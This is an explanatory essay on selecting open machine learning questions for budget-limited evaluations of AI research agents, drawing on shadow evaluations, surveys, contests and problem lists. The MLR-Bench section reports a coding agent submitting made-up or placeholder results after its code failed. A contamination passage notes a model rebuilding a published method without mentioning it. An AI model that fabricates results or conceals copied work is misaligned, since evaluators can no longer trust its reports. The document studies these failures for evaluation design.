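# Choosing open machine learning research questions that AI agents can be tested on within a limited budget

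## Open research questions in evaluations of AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that does research on its own over many steps, writing code, running experiments and reading the results before choosing what to do next. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies tools, memory, instructions and the loop that keeps it running. Evaluators test these agents partly because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research. Some tests set a task that a program can score. Others give the agent a machine learning question with no answer key, and people or other models judge the resulting research.

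When an evaluation has no answer key, the choice of question matters a great deal. The agent has to be able to make progress with the compute and time it has. The answer should not already be published where the agent could have read it, and finding it should take actual research.

### From a question to a written result

An agent begins with a short brief that gives the question, some background, what to hand in and how much it may spend. It searches the literature, writes down some hypotheses and tries them in small experiments. It drops some hypotheses and runs larger experiments on the rest, often repeating a training run with a new seed (the number that fixes the run's randomness) to see how much the result varies by chance. Then it drafts a paper, collects criticism from reviewing software and revises. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,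 followed two agents from brief to finished paper. The work took six days and used hundreds of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

### Verifiable tasks and open questions

A verifiable task has a fixed metric and a program that computes it. For example, a task might read, "Here is a training script for a small image classifier. Make it reach 94% accuracy on these test images in as few seconds as possible." The agent can change something, time the run, keep or discard the change, and repeat this five hundred times.

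An invented example of an open question is whether a small language model that gets worse at arithmetic after further training on poetry has lost the skill or only stopped using it. No ready-made measurement answers this, so the agent must first decide what "lost" would mean in practice. If a few worked sums in the prompt restore the old accuracy, that would be some evidence that the model still has the skill. It would suggest the opposite if retraining the model on sums takes as long as it did the first time. Both could happen in the same model, and the agent would then have to work out what to conclude.

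Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a prediction error of 3.28 on held-out text in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, asked an agent whether the "personas" of language models, their stable patterns of behaviour, can be taken apart, measured and controlled by changing the models' weights.

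A question can have an unknown best answer without being open in the sense used here. Nobody knows the smallest possible number of steps in the training contest, for example, but the contest is verifiable because everyone agrees beforehand on how to count them. Many real research problems have both open and verifiable parts. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 unpublished follow-up problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Some require a method that beats a baseline on a set measure. In about half, the agent must instead decide which experiment would answer the question before it runs anything. One such problem is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

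### Why a fixed metric is not enough

Scoring on verifiable tasks is objective, repeatable, and costs little even when done a thousand times. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but object that these tasks leave a good part of research untested: choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing when an approach has failed and it is time to start over. An agent cannot do these things by making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score. Given the poetry question, an agent that worked only this way might train the model until its arithmetic recovered and submit the improved model, which would be decent engineering but would not answer the question.

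Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) raise a second complaint in *Open-Endedness Bench*: when an agent goes hours without improvement, the outcome score doesn't distinguish patiently eliminating dead ends from thrashing aimlessly.

Some recent results suggest that AI agents can do well at engineering but poorly at research. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published an update on model capabilities by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents managed all the engineering but expert graders rejected both papers,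 though this is weak evidence because there were only two.

Testing agents on open questions may be an unnecessary expense if AI progress comes mostly from improving well-defined numbers, since speed contests already measure that. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect gains on narrow tasks such as efficiency, but doubt that these will add up to explosive progress. This is their judgment, not a finding, and they acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. Tests on open questions are still worth running before the dispute is settled, because if open-ended research turns out to matter, only they will show whether agents can do it.

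### Two budgets

The word "budget" has two meanings in this field. One is the per-question budget, which is what an agent may use on one attempt at one question. Its main parts are computing (in GPU-hours), the cost of running the language model (usually in dollars) and clock time. Some designers add human labour. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the budget in full. Its agents propose research but don't run it, and each proposal must fit a stated cap, which comes in three sizes. A plan that ignores the cap to be more ambitious fails on feasibility.

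| Version | Processors | GPU-hours | Credit for paid model calls | Calendar time | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 20 | $20 | 2 weeks | 8 hours |
| Academic | 4 | 200 | $200 | 8 weeks | 40 hours |
| Lab | 8 | 2,000 | $2,000 | 16 weeks | 80 hours |

The parts of a budget constrain one another. An agent with eight GPUs would need 250 hours, or more than ten days, to use 2,000 GPU-hours, so it could not use them all within a six-day deadline. Which part runs out first also depends on the agent. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model usage over six days. Their two main runs used less than half of that money, but in a later run on one of the same questions, a different model spent it all in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

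The evaluation budget is everything the designers can spend, including on work the agent never sees. Roughly,

total cost = Q × F + Q × A × R × (C + G),

where Q is the number of questions, F the cost of finding and checking one question, A the number of agents, R the number of attempts each agent makes at each question, C the cost of one attempt and G the cost of grading it. Lee and colleagues had 15 questions, nine agents and one submission from each agent per question, which makes 135 submissions. Producing these took about 1,943 hours of running time, or 14 hours each on average, and automated grading took another 63.

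Kirgis and colleagues say they stopped at two papers partly because each review needed experts who could spend days on it. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the team also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. When the grading cost G is that large, designers save little by reducing C, the allowance for each attempt. When a program does the grading, C makes up most of the cost, so doubling it means giving up nearly half of the questions or half of the attempts.

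### Three ways a question fails

A question can require more compute than the budget allows. Suppose the designers ask the poetry question about a model so large that one round of further training takes 40 GPU-hours. A careful researcher would want to compare poetry with, for example, prose, computer code and legal text, using five seeds for each because single runs could differ by luck. That is 4 × 5 × 40 = 800 GPU-hours. Under the academic cap of 200, the agent gets five runs, one for each kind of text and one to spare. Graders will rightly find the evidence weak, and anyone who reads the low grade will take the agent for a careless experimenter, even though a professor with the same cap could not have run the full comparison either.

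When an agent does badly on an open question, the reason may be that it had too little time or computing. Kirgis and colleagues had to address this possibility because the original papers took much longer to produce and used far more computing. They reply that neither agent in the two main runs used up its computing allowance, and that the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, not to the number of experiments. I find this fairly persuasive for those two runs, but less so for the later one, which ran out of money.

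 In that later run, the team itself traces the underpowered experiments partly to the spent budget.

An agent may also have already seen the answer to a question, in its training data or on the web during the test, which evaluators call contamination. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose training data probably included that paper, scored highest. Astra had rebuilt part of the published method without mentioning it, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization, so the ranking alone was not good evidence that Astra was the best at inventing techniques.

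Finally, a trivial answer may satisfy the question. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to use small training runs to predict how well a model would perform with much more computing. It made its prediction without training models at different scales. If it scored well, evaluators would credit it with planning and interpreting a series of experiments that it never ran. The poetry question has the same weakness. An agent could put two worked sums in the prompt, see the accuracy recover, and report after ten minutes, perhaps correctly, that the model had only stopped using the skill.

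Questions that exceed the budget lower scores, while questions with known or trivial answers raise them. A set containing both kinds can therefore produce an ordinary average, and the designers couldn't detect either problem from that average alone.

### The path of a candidate question

Candidate questions come from working researchers, published lists of open problems and workshop calls for papers. In a shadow evaluation, for instance, the question comes from an unpublished paper whose authors later grade the agent's work.

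Next, designers estimate the resources a competent attempt would need and compare them with the per-question budget. Lee and colleagues consulted the scientist behind each problem, and assigned a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) to six of the 15 problems and an ordinary processor to the other nine. If a question exceeds the budget, designers may replace it with a smaller version, called a proxy question. For example, using a model that takes two GPU-hours per round of training instead of 40 reduces the poetry comparison from 800 GPU-hours to 40.

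The novelty check involves searching the literature and asking people who would know whether the question has already been answered. If the question is shrunk, the check has to be done or repeated afterwards, because the smaller question is a different one. The smaller question may also be more likely to have an existing answer, since inexpensive experiments are the most likely to have been run already.

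For the triviality check, the designers write the laziest answer they can think of, or let an agent make a pilot run, and ask whether a grader would have to accept the result. If so, they can often fix the question in its final wording. The persona question from Kirgis and colleagues required at least one test on a behaviour that the agent had not directly trained the model to show, which rules out training a trait into a model and then measuring that same trait. The poetry question could require two kinds of evidence that could disagree, as well as the spread of results across seeds.

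Each such demand also gives the agent some guidance on how to do the research, and designers differ over how much to give. The researchers who worded the questions for Kirgis and colleagues avoided hinting at promising paths. Lee and colleagues state every condition for success in the brief and leave the agent to work out how to meet them. Scientists made 112 edits to the drafts of these briefs.

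## Asking working researchers for questions

Researchers usually have more questions than they have time to answer, and they tend to know which ones are still open. Designers can interview them, put out an open call, or partner with researchers who have an unpublished paper. Designers who do research themselves can also use questions from their own work. These methods take anywhere from an hour's conversation to several days of writing and reviewing, and some produce nothing that an agent could start work on.

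### Interviews

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers about their jobs and how to test whether AI could do them. The group invited people with recent papers in the field, people it already knew, and people these contacts recommended (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). Four of the eight had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source models, and two were graduate students. Each gave an hour, and Owen mentions no payment. The report identifies the participants only as P1 to P8, which probably made it easier for those at companies to talk about their work.

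Participants spent very little of that hour being asked for new tests. For 20 to 40 minutes they commented on two tasks that evaluators were already developing. One asked an agent to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) with a version that needs less computation, retrain the model and measure its performance. The other asked it to fix a timing bug in code for graphics processors. Owen chose tasks that were too hard for the agents of 2024 but easier than solving a recent open problem in machine learning, so the discussion did not start from open research questions.

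The interviewer then asked what other tasks the tests should include. Three participants wanted tasks that take up a lot of researchers' time, such as watching over training runs. P5 pointed out that neither of the two tasks involved building or adjusting a dataset, which takes a good deal of effort in practice. P7 suggested finding an obscure bug on a public forum and inventing a similar one, so that a model could not simply remember the solution. P6 proposed a harder task, in which agents improve a system that has nothing wrong with it by changing something of their own choosing, for example to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%. P7 also proposed a harder task, working out scaling laws for a particular application, which means using small experiments to predict how a larger model will behave. Shi and colleagues later set agents a task like this. Five of the eight participants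 said they would rather measure how much faster researchers work with AI tools than test agents working alone.

The interviews produced few open questions. P6's example has a fixed metric, so a program could score it. "Scaling laws for a particular application" isn't a question until someone picks the application, the models and how far ahead to predict. An interviewer could ask directly for unanswered questions, but someone would still have to write the brief afterwards.

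Interviews are better at turning up work that papers leave out. Much of P5's job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would not mention. Six participants also stressed that planning and forming hypotheses, though quick, matter a great deal to a project, and P3 said that an uninteresting topic makes everything after it worse. An evaluation that gives the agent a question, however good, does not test its choice of topic.

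### Open calls and commissioned questions

In an open call, the people who respond write the questions or tasks. OpenRSI, an open research community with partners at several US universities, publicly invites people to contribute tasks to its index of AI research agents, and seeks sponsors for the computing on the same page. An open call is manageable for OpenRSI because its tasks are verifiable, so the organizers can check a stranger's task by running the scoring program. They would need an expert to check a stranger's open question, to judge whether it had already been answered and whether the answer would matter.

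A call for questions also needs to state a budget, because without one a small team could easily receive good questions that it can't run. OpenRSI's sample tasks take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. The largest takes about ten times the lab-sized cap that Zhou and colleagues set.

Designers can reward contributors with public credit. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work in the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering, and a public page for its contributors. Public credit costs almost nothing, but it carries a small risk when the questions are open, because an agent with web access could look up a contributor's recent papers and find strong hints. Designers can avoid this by publishing the names after the test.

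Companies can also commission questions. OpenAI worked with 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, on a set of research questions in the natural sciences. It discarded some of the questions that its internal models got right, so it expects the remaining set to be somewhat biased against its models. Applying the same filter to open questions would take a lot of expert time, since an expert would have to grade each trial attempt to tell whether the question was too easy.

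Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 the startup Synthetic Sciences gave agents 12 hours and access to H100s for each of 25 open machine learning problems, 15 of which it is making public. *FrontierML* does not mention who wrote or checked the problems.

### Questions from the evaluators' own work

Evaluators who do research can test agents on their own unanswered questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR similarly had models design new AI evaluations. Staff can write the questions during paid hours and keep them confidential by publishing nothing until the test is over. They can also tell fairly quickly whether an answer is any good, because they wanted the answer anyway.

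An organization that evaluates AI mostly has questions about evaluating AI, so its questions cover a narrow range. A model could be bad at those and good at, say, inventing training methods. The staff also both set the standard and judge whether models meet it, which is less of a problem if they write the standard down before the models run and publish the models' work afterwards.

### Shadow evaluations

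Kirgis and colleagues got their questions by partnering with the researchers who wrote two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, but not yet made public. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea came from coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a core team at Princeton University refined it.

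The first paper was about the personas of language models, and two of its authors, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the Institute, worked with the evaluation team. The second was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. Its question was how to build a detector for drops in such a model's accuracy, and the team worked with Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto on it.

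Before the run, the authors wrote the question, without hints, and some background. They also advised on how much budget the agent would need to give a substantive answer. After the run, they reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a top conference. The agent never saw the authors' own paper or its findings.

Besides its $3,000 of model usage, each agent had credit for graphics processors and a deadline of 120 hours. It worked on a virtual computer with full web access and could check its remaining money, computing and time whenever it wanted. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with the OpenClaw scaffold, which works with models from different companies. The team changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine learning research in general, so that the instructions would not include advice on either question. At the original deadline, both agents had drafts that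 their own automated reviewers rated as weak rejects, and the team gave them another 24 hours. In total, the personas agent spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%.

Before these runs, the team had tried both questions on the same model with its reasoning switched off. The papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors. That was sensible, because people who spend days reviewing a very bad paper may not want to review another.

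The authors gave the two main papers these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". In a survey before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn a weak accept or better. The authors were still impressed by the literature reviews and interested in some of the minor findings, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas.

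In the later run, which ran out of money, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The limits on time and model usage stayed the same, and OpenAI donated the usage. The agent again made no new contribution, but it did find a real dataset that had changed over time or place, whereas the first agent had mostly altered its data artificially.

A bug in OpenClaw caused 14 session resets in the first TabPFN run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, so OpenClaw could plausibly have caused the failure. The rerun used a different model and scaffold and failed in a similar way, which makes that explanation less likely. If the rerun had done better, it would have been hard to tell whether the new model or the new scaffold had made the difference.

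The papers had to stay offline until the runs ended, because an agent with web access can read anything the authors have posted. The personas paper came out in July 2026, after the experiments. The TabPFN paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they printed the question but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs. A question can also reach outsiders during a run, because the agents sent their drafts to outside reviewing services. Authors who worry about competitors would do better to volunteer a paper they have already submitted than one they are halfway through.

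### One question from each paper

A conference paper often answers several questions. For the poetry example, these might be whether the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic, whether other kinds of text cause the same damage, what changes inside the model, and how to prevent the damage. Comparing kinds of text on the large model would alone exceed the academic cap.

Kirgis and colleagues took only one central question from each paper. The original authors could estimate what a single question would need. An agent that had to cover a whole paper in six days might do all of it badly, and nobody could tell whether it had lacked ability or time. Failure on one question with a matching budget is better evidence about the agent's ability. The team makes this argument in reply to the complaint that six days was too short.

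The authors' estimate could still be too low. People who have found an approach that works remember what it cost, and may underestimate the expense of the dead ends an agent starting fresh will also have to go through. This probably did little harm in the two main runs, which left money unspent.

Another problem is that the agent gets one question, but the authors grade its paper by the standard of a full conference submission, so a competent answer may look thin. There is little sign of this in the reviews, since badly chosen experiments and data would be faults in a short paper too. The mismatch could matter more with a better agent, and designers could then ask the authors for a second score on how well the paper answers their question.

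### Recruiting authors and relying on their grades

Machine learning conferences receive more submissions every year, so there are plenty of unpublished questions, but willing authors are harder to find. Both papers came from people close to the evaluation. Two of the personas paper's authors worked at the institute where the idea arose, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-wrote the TabPFN paper. Questions from such a small group will lean towards what that group finds interesting, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions might not represent other kinds of AI research.

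Authors with no such connection need a reason to take part. Africa, Voudouris, Nguyen and Rabanser are all coauthors of the evaluation paper, which is a decent academic reward for the work. Volunteers may also get results that are useful for their own research. For example, the personas agent found that training a model narrowly on a misaligned style of writing did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result that Kirgis and colleagues call potentially interesting.

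Authors bring knowledge that few other graders have. Nguyen, for example, could name the earlier papers whose work the TabPFN agent had largely repeated. But authors who have spent months on one approach may mark down any other, and in this case they also knew that an AI had written the paper. Kirgis and colleagues admit both problems. Unfamiliarity with the agents' initial direction probably did not cause the rejections, because the authors had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own. An automated reviewer that saw only the finished paper also raised many of the same faults, but its agreement adds little support because it never accepted anything in fifteen rounds of revision.

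Conference reviewers would have no such attachment, but their decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Outside experts with more time might do better. A parallel project in the natural sciences used domain experts who had not written the original studies, but those studies were already public, so the agents could have seen the answers.

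An author's preferences can also enter through the wording of the question. The briefs left much of the method open, but they did set some conditions. The personas agent had to change a model's weights rather than its internal activations, and the TabPFN detector had to depend on something peculiar to that family of models. An agent with a good reason to depart from these conditions would have been answering a different question. A researcher from outside the project could read the brief beforehand and strike out any condition the question doesn't need. The evaluators have preferences too, and in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* Kapoor and Narayanan say they are interested in adding "adversarial collaborators" to the core team.

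Researchers may overrate the importance of the questions they contribute. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how Epoch sorts a collection of unsolved math problems by significance, relying on the opinions of mathematicians, most notably an editorial board. A few machine learning researchers could check a list of candidate questions in the same way without much trouble, since they would have to read only the questions and not the agents' papers.

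Writing questions and reviewing the agents' papers also takes researchers' time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher needs five hours to write a question and advise on the budget, and 16 hours to review each paper. Testing one agent would then take 21 hours of the researcher's time, and testing four would take 69, nearly all of it spent reviewing. Designers can reduce this by sending researchers only the papers that pass a first reading, as the team did after its pilot runs. Lee and colleagues left the grading to software, but that works only if someone can write down in advance what a good answer must contain.

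Designers can also spread the work of obtaining a question over several evaluations by reusing it, but only until the paper behind it comes out. After that, contamination becomes a risk, and they have to recruit new authors. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol needed no new question because the TabPFN paper was still offline. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of these evaluations on a larger set of papers, so they will have to recruit authors repeatedly.

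## Drawing questions from open-problem lists, workshop calls and surveys

Machine learning researchers often publish questions they want answered. Workshop organizers list topics in their calls for papers, surveys (articles that review the research on a subject) describe open problems, and a few researchers write long lists of projects for newcomers. Designers can copy these questions without recruiting anyone or waiting for an unpublished paper. But most of the questions need a lot of work before an agent could start on them, and some already have answers.

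### From public text to a brief

Designers first collect documents of one kind and remove duplicates. They extract the stated problem from each document, then add the background an agent needs and specify what it must submit.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a survey on tool learning, which is about how language models call outside software. They extracted four open problems that the survey's authors had stated:

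- choosing among thousands of tools when the documentation is too long for the model to read at once
- filling in complicated, nested parameters correctly
- resisting malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output
- coordinating several tool calls that run at the same time

The agent must propose a project on at least one of these, with the same budget as on every other task. Its proposal needs ten parts: title, question, hypothesis, method, experiments, baselines, success criteria, related work, limitations and resource plan. The fixed form lets a grader quickly see when a proposal lacks, say, a baseline.

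Some designers add much more background. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, also gives the agent an account of why each problem matters and what progress has been made, along with a list of references. The developers found candidate problems with a system that extracts information from papers, then read the source papers and later literature to check that nobody had published a complete solution. This background saves the agent time, but it also removes part of the research task, since researchers normally have to sum up earlier progress themselves.

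Extracting a problem can require the designer to invent much of it. Suppose a survey includes the sentence, "It remains unclear how further training on narrow kinds of text affects unrelated skills." To get from there to the poetry question, a designer would have to pick arithmetic as the skill, poetry as the text and a model that fits the budget. The designer would also have to notice that a model can stop using a skill without losing it.

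### Workshop calls

Conferences host workshops on narrower themes, and each workshop's organizers publish a call for papers that describes the theme. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned these calls into 201 tasks for *MLR-Bench*. They started with every workshop held over three years at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, then removed duplicates and kept the workshops that had complete information and a general audience. For each task, the agent reads a workshop's overview and topic list and has to produce a finished paper.

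A workshop call invites many different papers, so it doesn't pose a single research question. The 50 calls that Zhou and colleagues use include one from ICLR 2025 on AI agents for science. Its organizers list four broad areas: how to design such agents, how to validate them in theory, how to apply them in particular fields, and open problems such as keeping their knowledge up to date. An agent given this call could respond with a mathematical guarantee, a chemistry tool or a study of research ethics.

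An agent given a call therefore has to find its own question, a step that most evaluations of research agents leave out. But graders then have to compare papers on different questions, and an agent may score well because it picked an easy one. However, when eight scaffolds using the same model wrote proposals for the science workshop, six proposed some version of an agent that tries to disprove its own hypotheses.

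Workshop calls are easy to collect, but running the research takes much more work. Chen and colleagues had agents write ideas and proposals for all 201 tasks, but ran experiments on only ten, which they chose by hand to keep the work manageable. All ten came from ICLR 2025 workshops. Seven were in trustworthy AI, and the other three covered language models and theory. The benchmark therefore tests experimental work less widely than its total of 201 tasks in nine subject areas might suggest.

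Stopping at the proposal saves money, but proposals can make agents look better than they are. Six models averaged between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10 for their ideas across the 201 tasks. Three of these models averaged between 3.75 and 4.70 for finished papers on the ten selected tasks. The two scores use somewhat different criteria, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But in eight of the ten tasks, the coding agent reported made-up or placeholder results, often after its code had failed to run. Chen and colleagues had picked these proposals for their suitability, so unsuitable questions probably weren't the main cause. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may do much better.

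### Surveys

Surveys usually name particular problems, so a survey gives the agent a narrower starting point than a workshop call does. Zhou and colleagues took 50 surveys and kept the problems stated in each. A good survey draws on wide reading, so its problems are less likely than one laboratory's to reflect a private interest.

The problems are still very large, and one of them, resisting malicious instructions in tool output, could take a research field years. A designer with a six-day test might instead ask, "If we train a small model to ignore instructions in tool output, does the protection survive an attacker who knows how we trained it?" An agent could start on that question the same day, although the designer would still have to choose the model and decide how hard the attacker tries.

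For proposals, the extra focus made little difference to the scores, with averages for workshop calls and surveys differing by at most 0.17 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter, because the grading model gave nearly every proposal close to full marks on everything except novelty, so the averages had little room to differ.

### Which problem an agent picks

Zhou and colleagues also recorded which of a survey's problems each proposal took on. When eight scaffolds all ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 59.4% of their choices went to the problem chosen most often for that survey, and only 4.6% went to the fourth most popular. When one scaffold, CoI-Agent, ran on eight different models, those shares were 40.4% and 12.7%. The researchers conclude that the choice depends mostly on the model.

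Even if eight agents each picked at random from four problems, the most popular problem would get about 44% of the choices on average. The 59.4% share therefore suggests that Gemini 3.7 Flash tends to pick certain problems, while the 40.4% share gives no sign that the eight models tend to pick the same ones.

The comparison between the two percentages is less convincing because CoI-Agent tends to combine problems, and with Gemini it did so on 84% of the surveys. If each problem in a combined proposal counts as a choice, the choices would be spread across many problems regardless of the models' preferences. A better comparison would vary the model in a scaffold that usually keeps to one problem, such as SciMON, which did so on 88% of the surveys.

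Five of the eight scaffolds chose the problem of malicious instructions from the tool-learning survey. Designers who hand over a whole list may pay for several answers to one question and get none to the others. They can avoid this by assigning one problem per brief. Designers who ask a language model to pick the best questions from several surveys will probably also get many picks on the same topic.

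### Competitions

Conferences also host contests on problems that the organizers consider unsolved. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) turned seven of these contests into tasks for agents in *MLRC-Bench*. They wanted contests that standard algorithms can't solve and that need a new method, not just exhaustive tuning. The starter code, data and scoring procedure also had to be public, and the computing had to be affordable.

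| Contest | Year | What a solution has to do | Longest run | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | 2024 | Combine several language models into one | 1 hour | 48 GB |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 2024 | Find hidden phrases that make a tampered model misbehave | 0.5 hours | 48 GB |
| Temporal action localisation | 2024 | Mark when actions start and stop in a video | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
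| Rainfall prediction | 2023 | Predict rain from satellite data | 0.5 hours | 48 GB |
| Machine unlearning | 2023 | Make an image model forget part of its training data | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
| Next product recommendation | 2023 | Predict what a shopper will want next | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | 2022 | Learn new kinds of image from a few examples | 3.5 hours | 16 GB |

Zhang and colleagues rejected most contests at these conferences. Newer models had largely solved some. Others lacked data or code, were too old, needed little new algorithmic thinking, or relied on judges' opinions instead of a numerical score. Because judged contests were excluded, all seven selected tasks are verifiable.

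Competitions provide nearly everything an agent needs to begin, including a task description, working code for a simple method and, if the evaluators wish, ideas from the winning teams. In most of the contests, an attempt lasted at most five hours. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) also draws on contests but has no starter code, because its designers wanted to encourage agents to solve more of the problem themselves. An agent without starter code spends part of its budget on setup, so a low score may reflect software trouble more than a lack of ideas.

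The score is the share of the distance between the simple method and the best human entry that the agent covers:

score = 100 × (agent − simple method) ÷ (best human − simple method).

In the 2025 tests, the best model, an experimental version of Gemini, averaged 9.3, mostly because it scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction. Its average over the other six contests was 3.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the five models on several contests but scored −94.7 on machine unlearning, which pulled its overall average down to −5.2. Without that contest, the two models would have been almost level, at 9.9 for Gemini and 9.7 for Claude. With only seven tasks, the decision to include one contest can determine which model looks better.

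Designers who want an open question could use a contest's data and code but drop its metric. For machine unlearning, they might ask which part of the winning method makes a model lose what it learned from the removed images, and whether training on similar images restores it. The agent would start from working code, and the contest's time limits would give designers a rough idea of how long one run takes.

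### Lists written for researchers

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a series of posts by Neel Nanda. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network does what it does from the numbers inside it. Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories, from very small language models to image recognition, and wrote them mainly for people new to the field. Each problem has a difficulty rating. An online table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, collects the problems and has 339 entries.

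| Rating | Nanda's rough guess at the work involved | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation | 64 |
| B | At least several weeks | 169 |
| C | Easily two to three months | 91 |
| D | Only a rough idea, which needs significant planning first | 15 |

Some entries are detailed enough for an agent to start immediately. One A-rated entry concerns how language models complete a sentence like "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name when Mary has appeared earlier in the text. Researchers had already found the circuit, or group of components, responsible for this in GPT-2 Small. The task is to check whether the same circuit appears in a set of models from Stanford, and according to the entry, existing code will work almost unchanged. This is a good beginner's project, but an agent could finish it by rerunning someone else's analysis.

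A D-rated entry at the other end reads, in full, "Explore Deep Double Descent". Double descent is a pattern in which some models' errors fall, rise and then fall again as the models get larger. An agent could do almost anything in response, and graders would have no agreed standard for what counts as an answer.

Most entries fall in between. Two come close to the poetry question. One is to find out how further training changes a model's performance on its original kind of text. The other is to copy internal activity between the old and the retrained model to see how hard it is to restore performance. Neither specifies a model, a text or a skill, so a designer would need to add all three. Some context also went missing when the problems moved into the table, and its maintainer advises people to read the original post before starting.

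A few entries aren't research questions. One is a call for help with feature requests for a software library, and several leave readers to choose what to study.

The ratings are more useful for judging how well defined a problem is than for estimating how much time and compute an agent would need. They are guesses about how long a person would take, which may be very different for an agent, and they do not measure compute. Many of the problems use tiny models and would need few GPU-hours, but one C-rated problem involves an 11-billion-parameter model and comes with a warning to "expect major infrastructure pain".

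Lists like this go out of date quickly. In July 2024, about a year and a half after starting the series, Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. The series didn't cover sparse autoencoders, for instance, which split a network's activity into many simpler pieces and had since become a major topic. One D-rated problem was to find a useful way to interpret models with a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that choose and apply analysis tools on their own. The open problem it identifies is how to make tools that clearly help these agents, since some existing ones do not.

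The table has a column for existing work, but designers can't rely on it to show which questions are still open. One entry asks how models continue sequences such as the days of the week. A contributor describes the preliminary work on it as "rushed and crude", so the question may well still be open. A question with an empty cell may already have been studied, because the maintainer may not have been told about the paper.

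Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote a newer review of the same field, also called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has many authors, including Nanda, from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, so it probably gives a fairer picture of what the field considers important than one person's list. It also cites later work that is relevant to at least three of Nanda's entries, including one on finding circuits automatically.

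It is harder to turn into briefs, however, because Sharkey and colleagues discuss the problems in prose and don't rate them. One problem is why a sparse autoencoder sometimes has no latent for a concept that people expect to find. An agent could work on that by picking a concept the model clearly uses, training autoencoders of different sizes, and checking which ones have a latent for it. Another problem is what a "feature" of a network is. A philosopher might make progress on that without any computing, but it would be hard to say what an agent should hand in after six days.

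### Unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a much larger public source outside machine learning research. They collected unanswered questions from 80 sites in Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people post questions and vote on them. The questions ranged from mathematics to science fiction, and the team filtered them in three stages.

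| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions collected | About 3,000,000 |
| After rules on age, views, votes and answers | 33,916 |
| After screening by language models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |

The rules cost very little to run and removed almost 99% of the questions. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all and rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also had to meet minimum view and vote counts, which varied by site.

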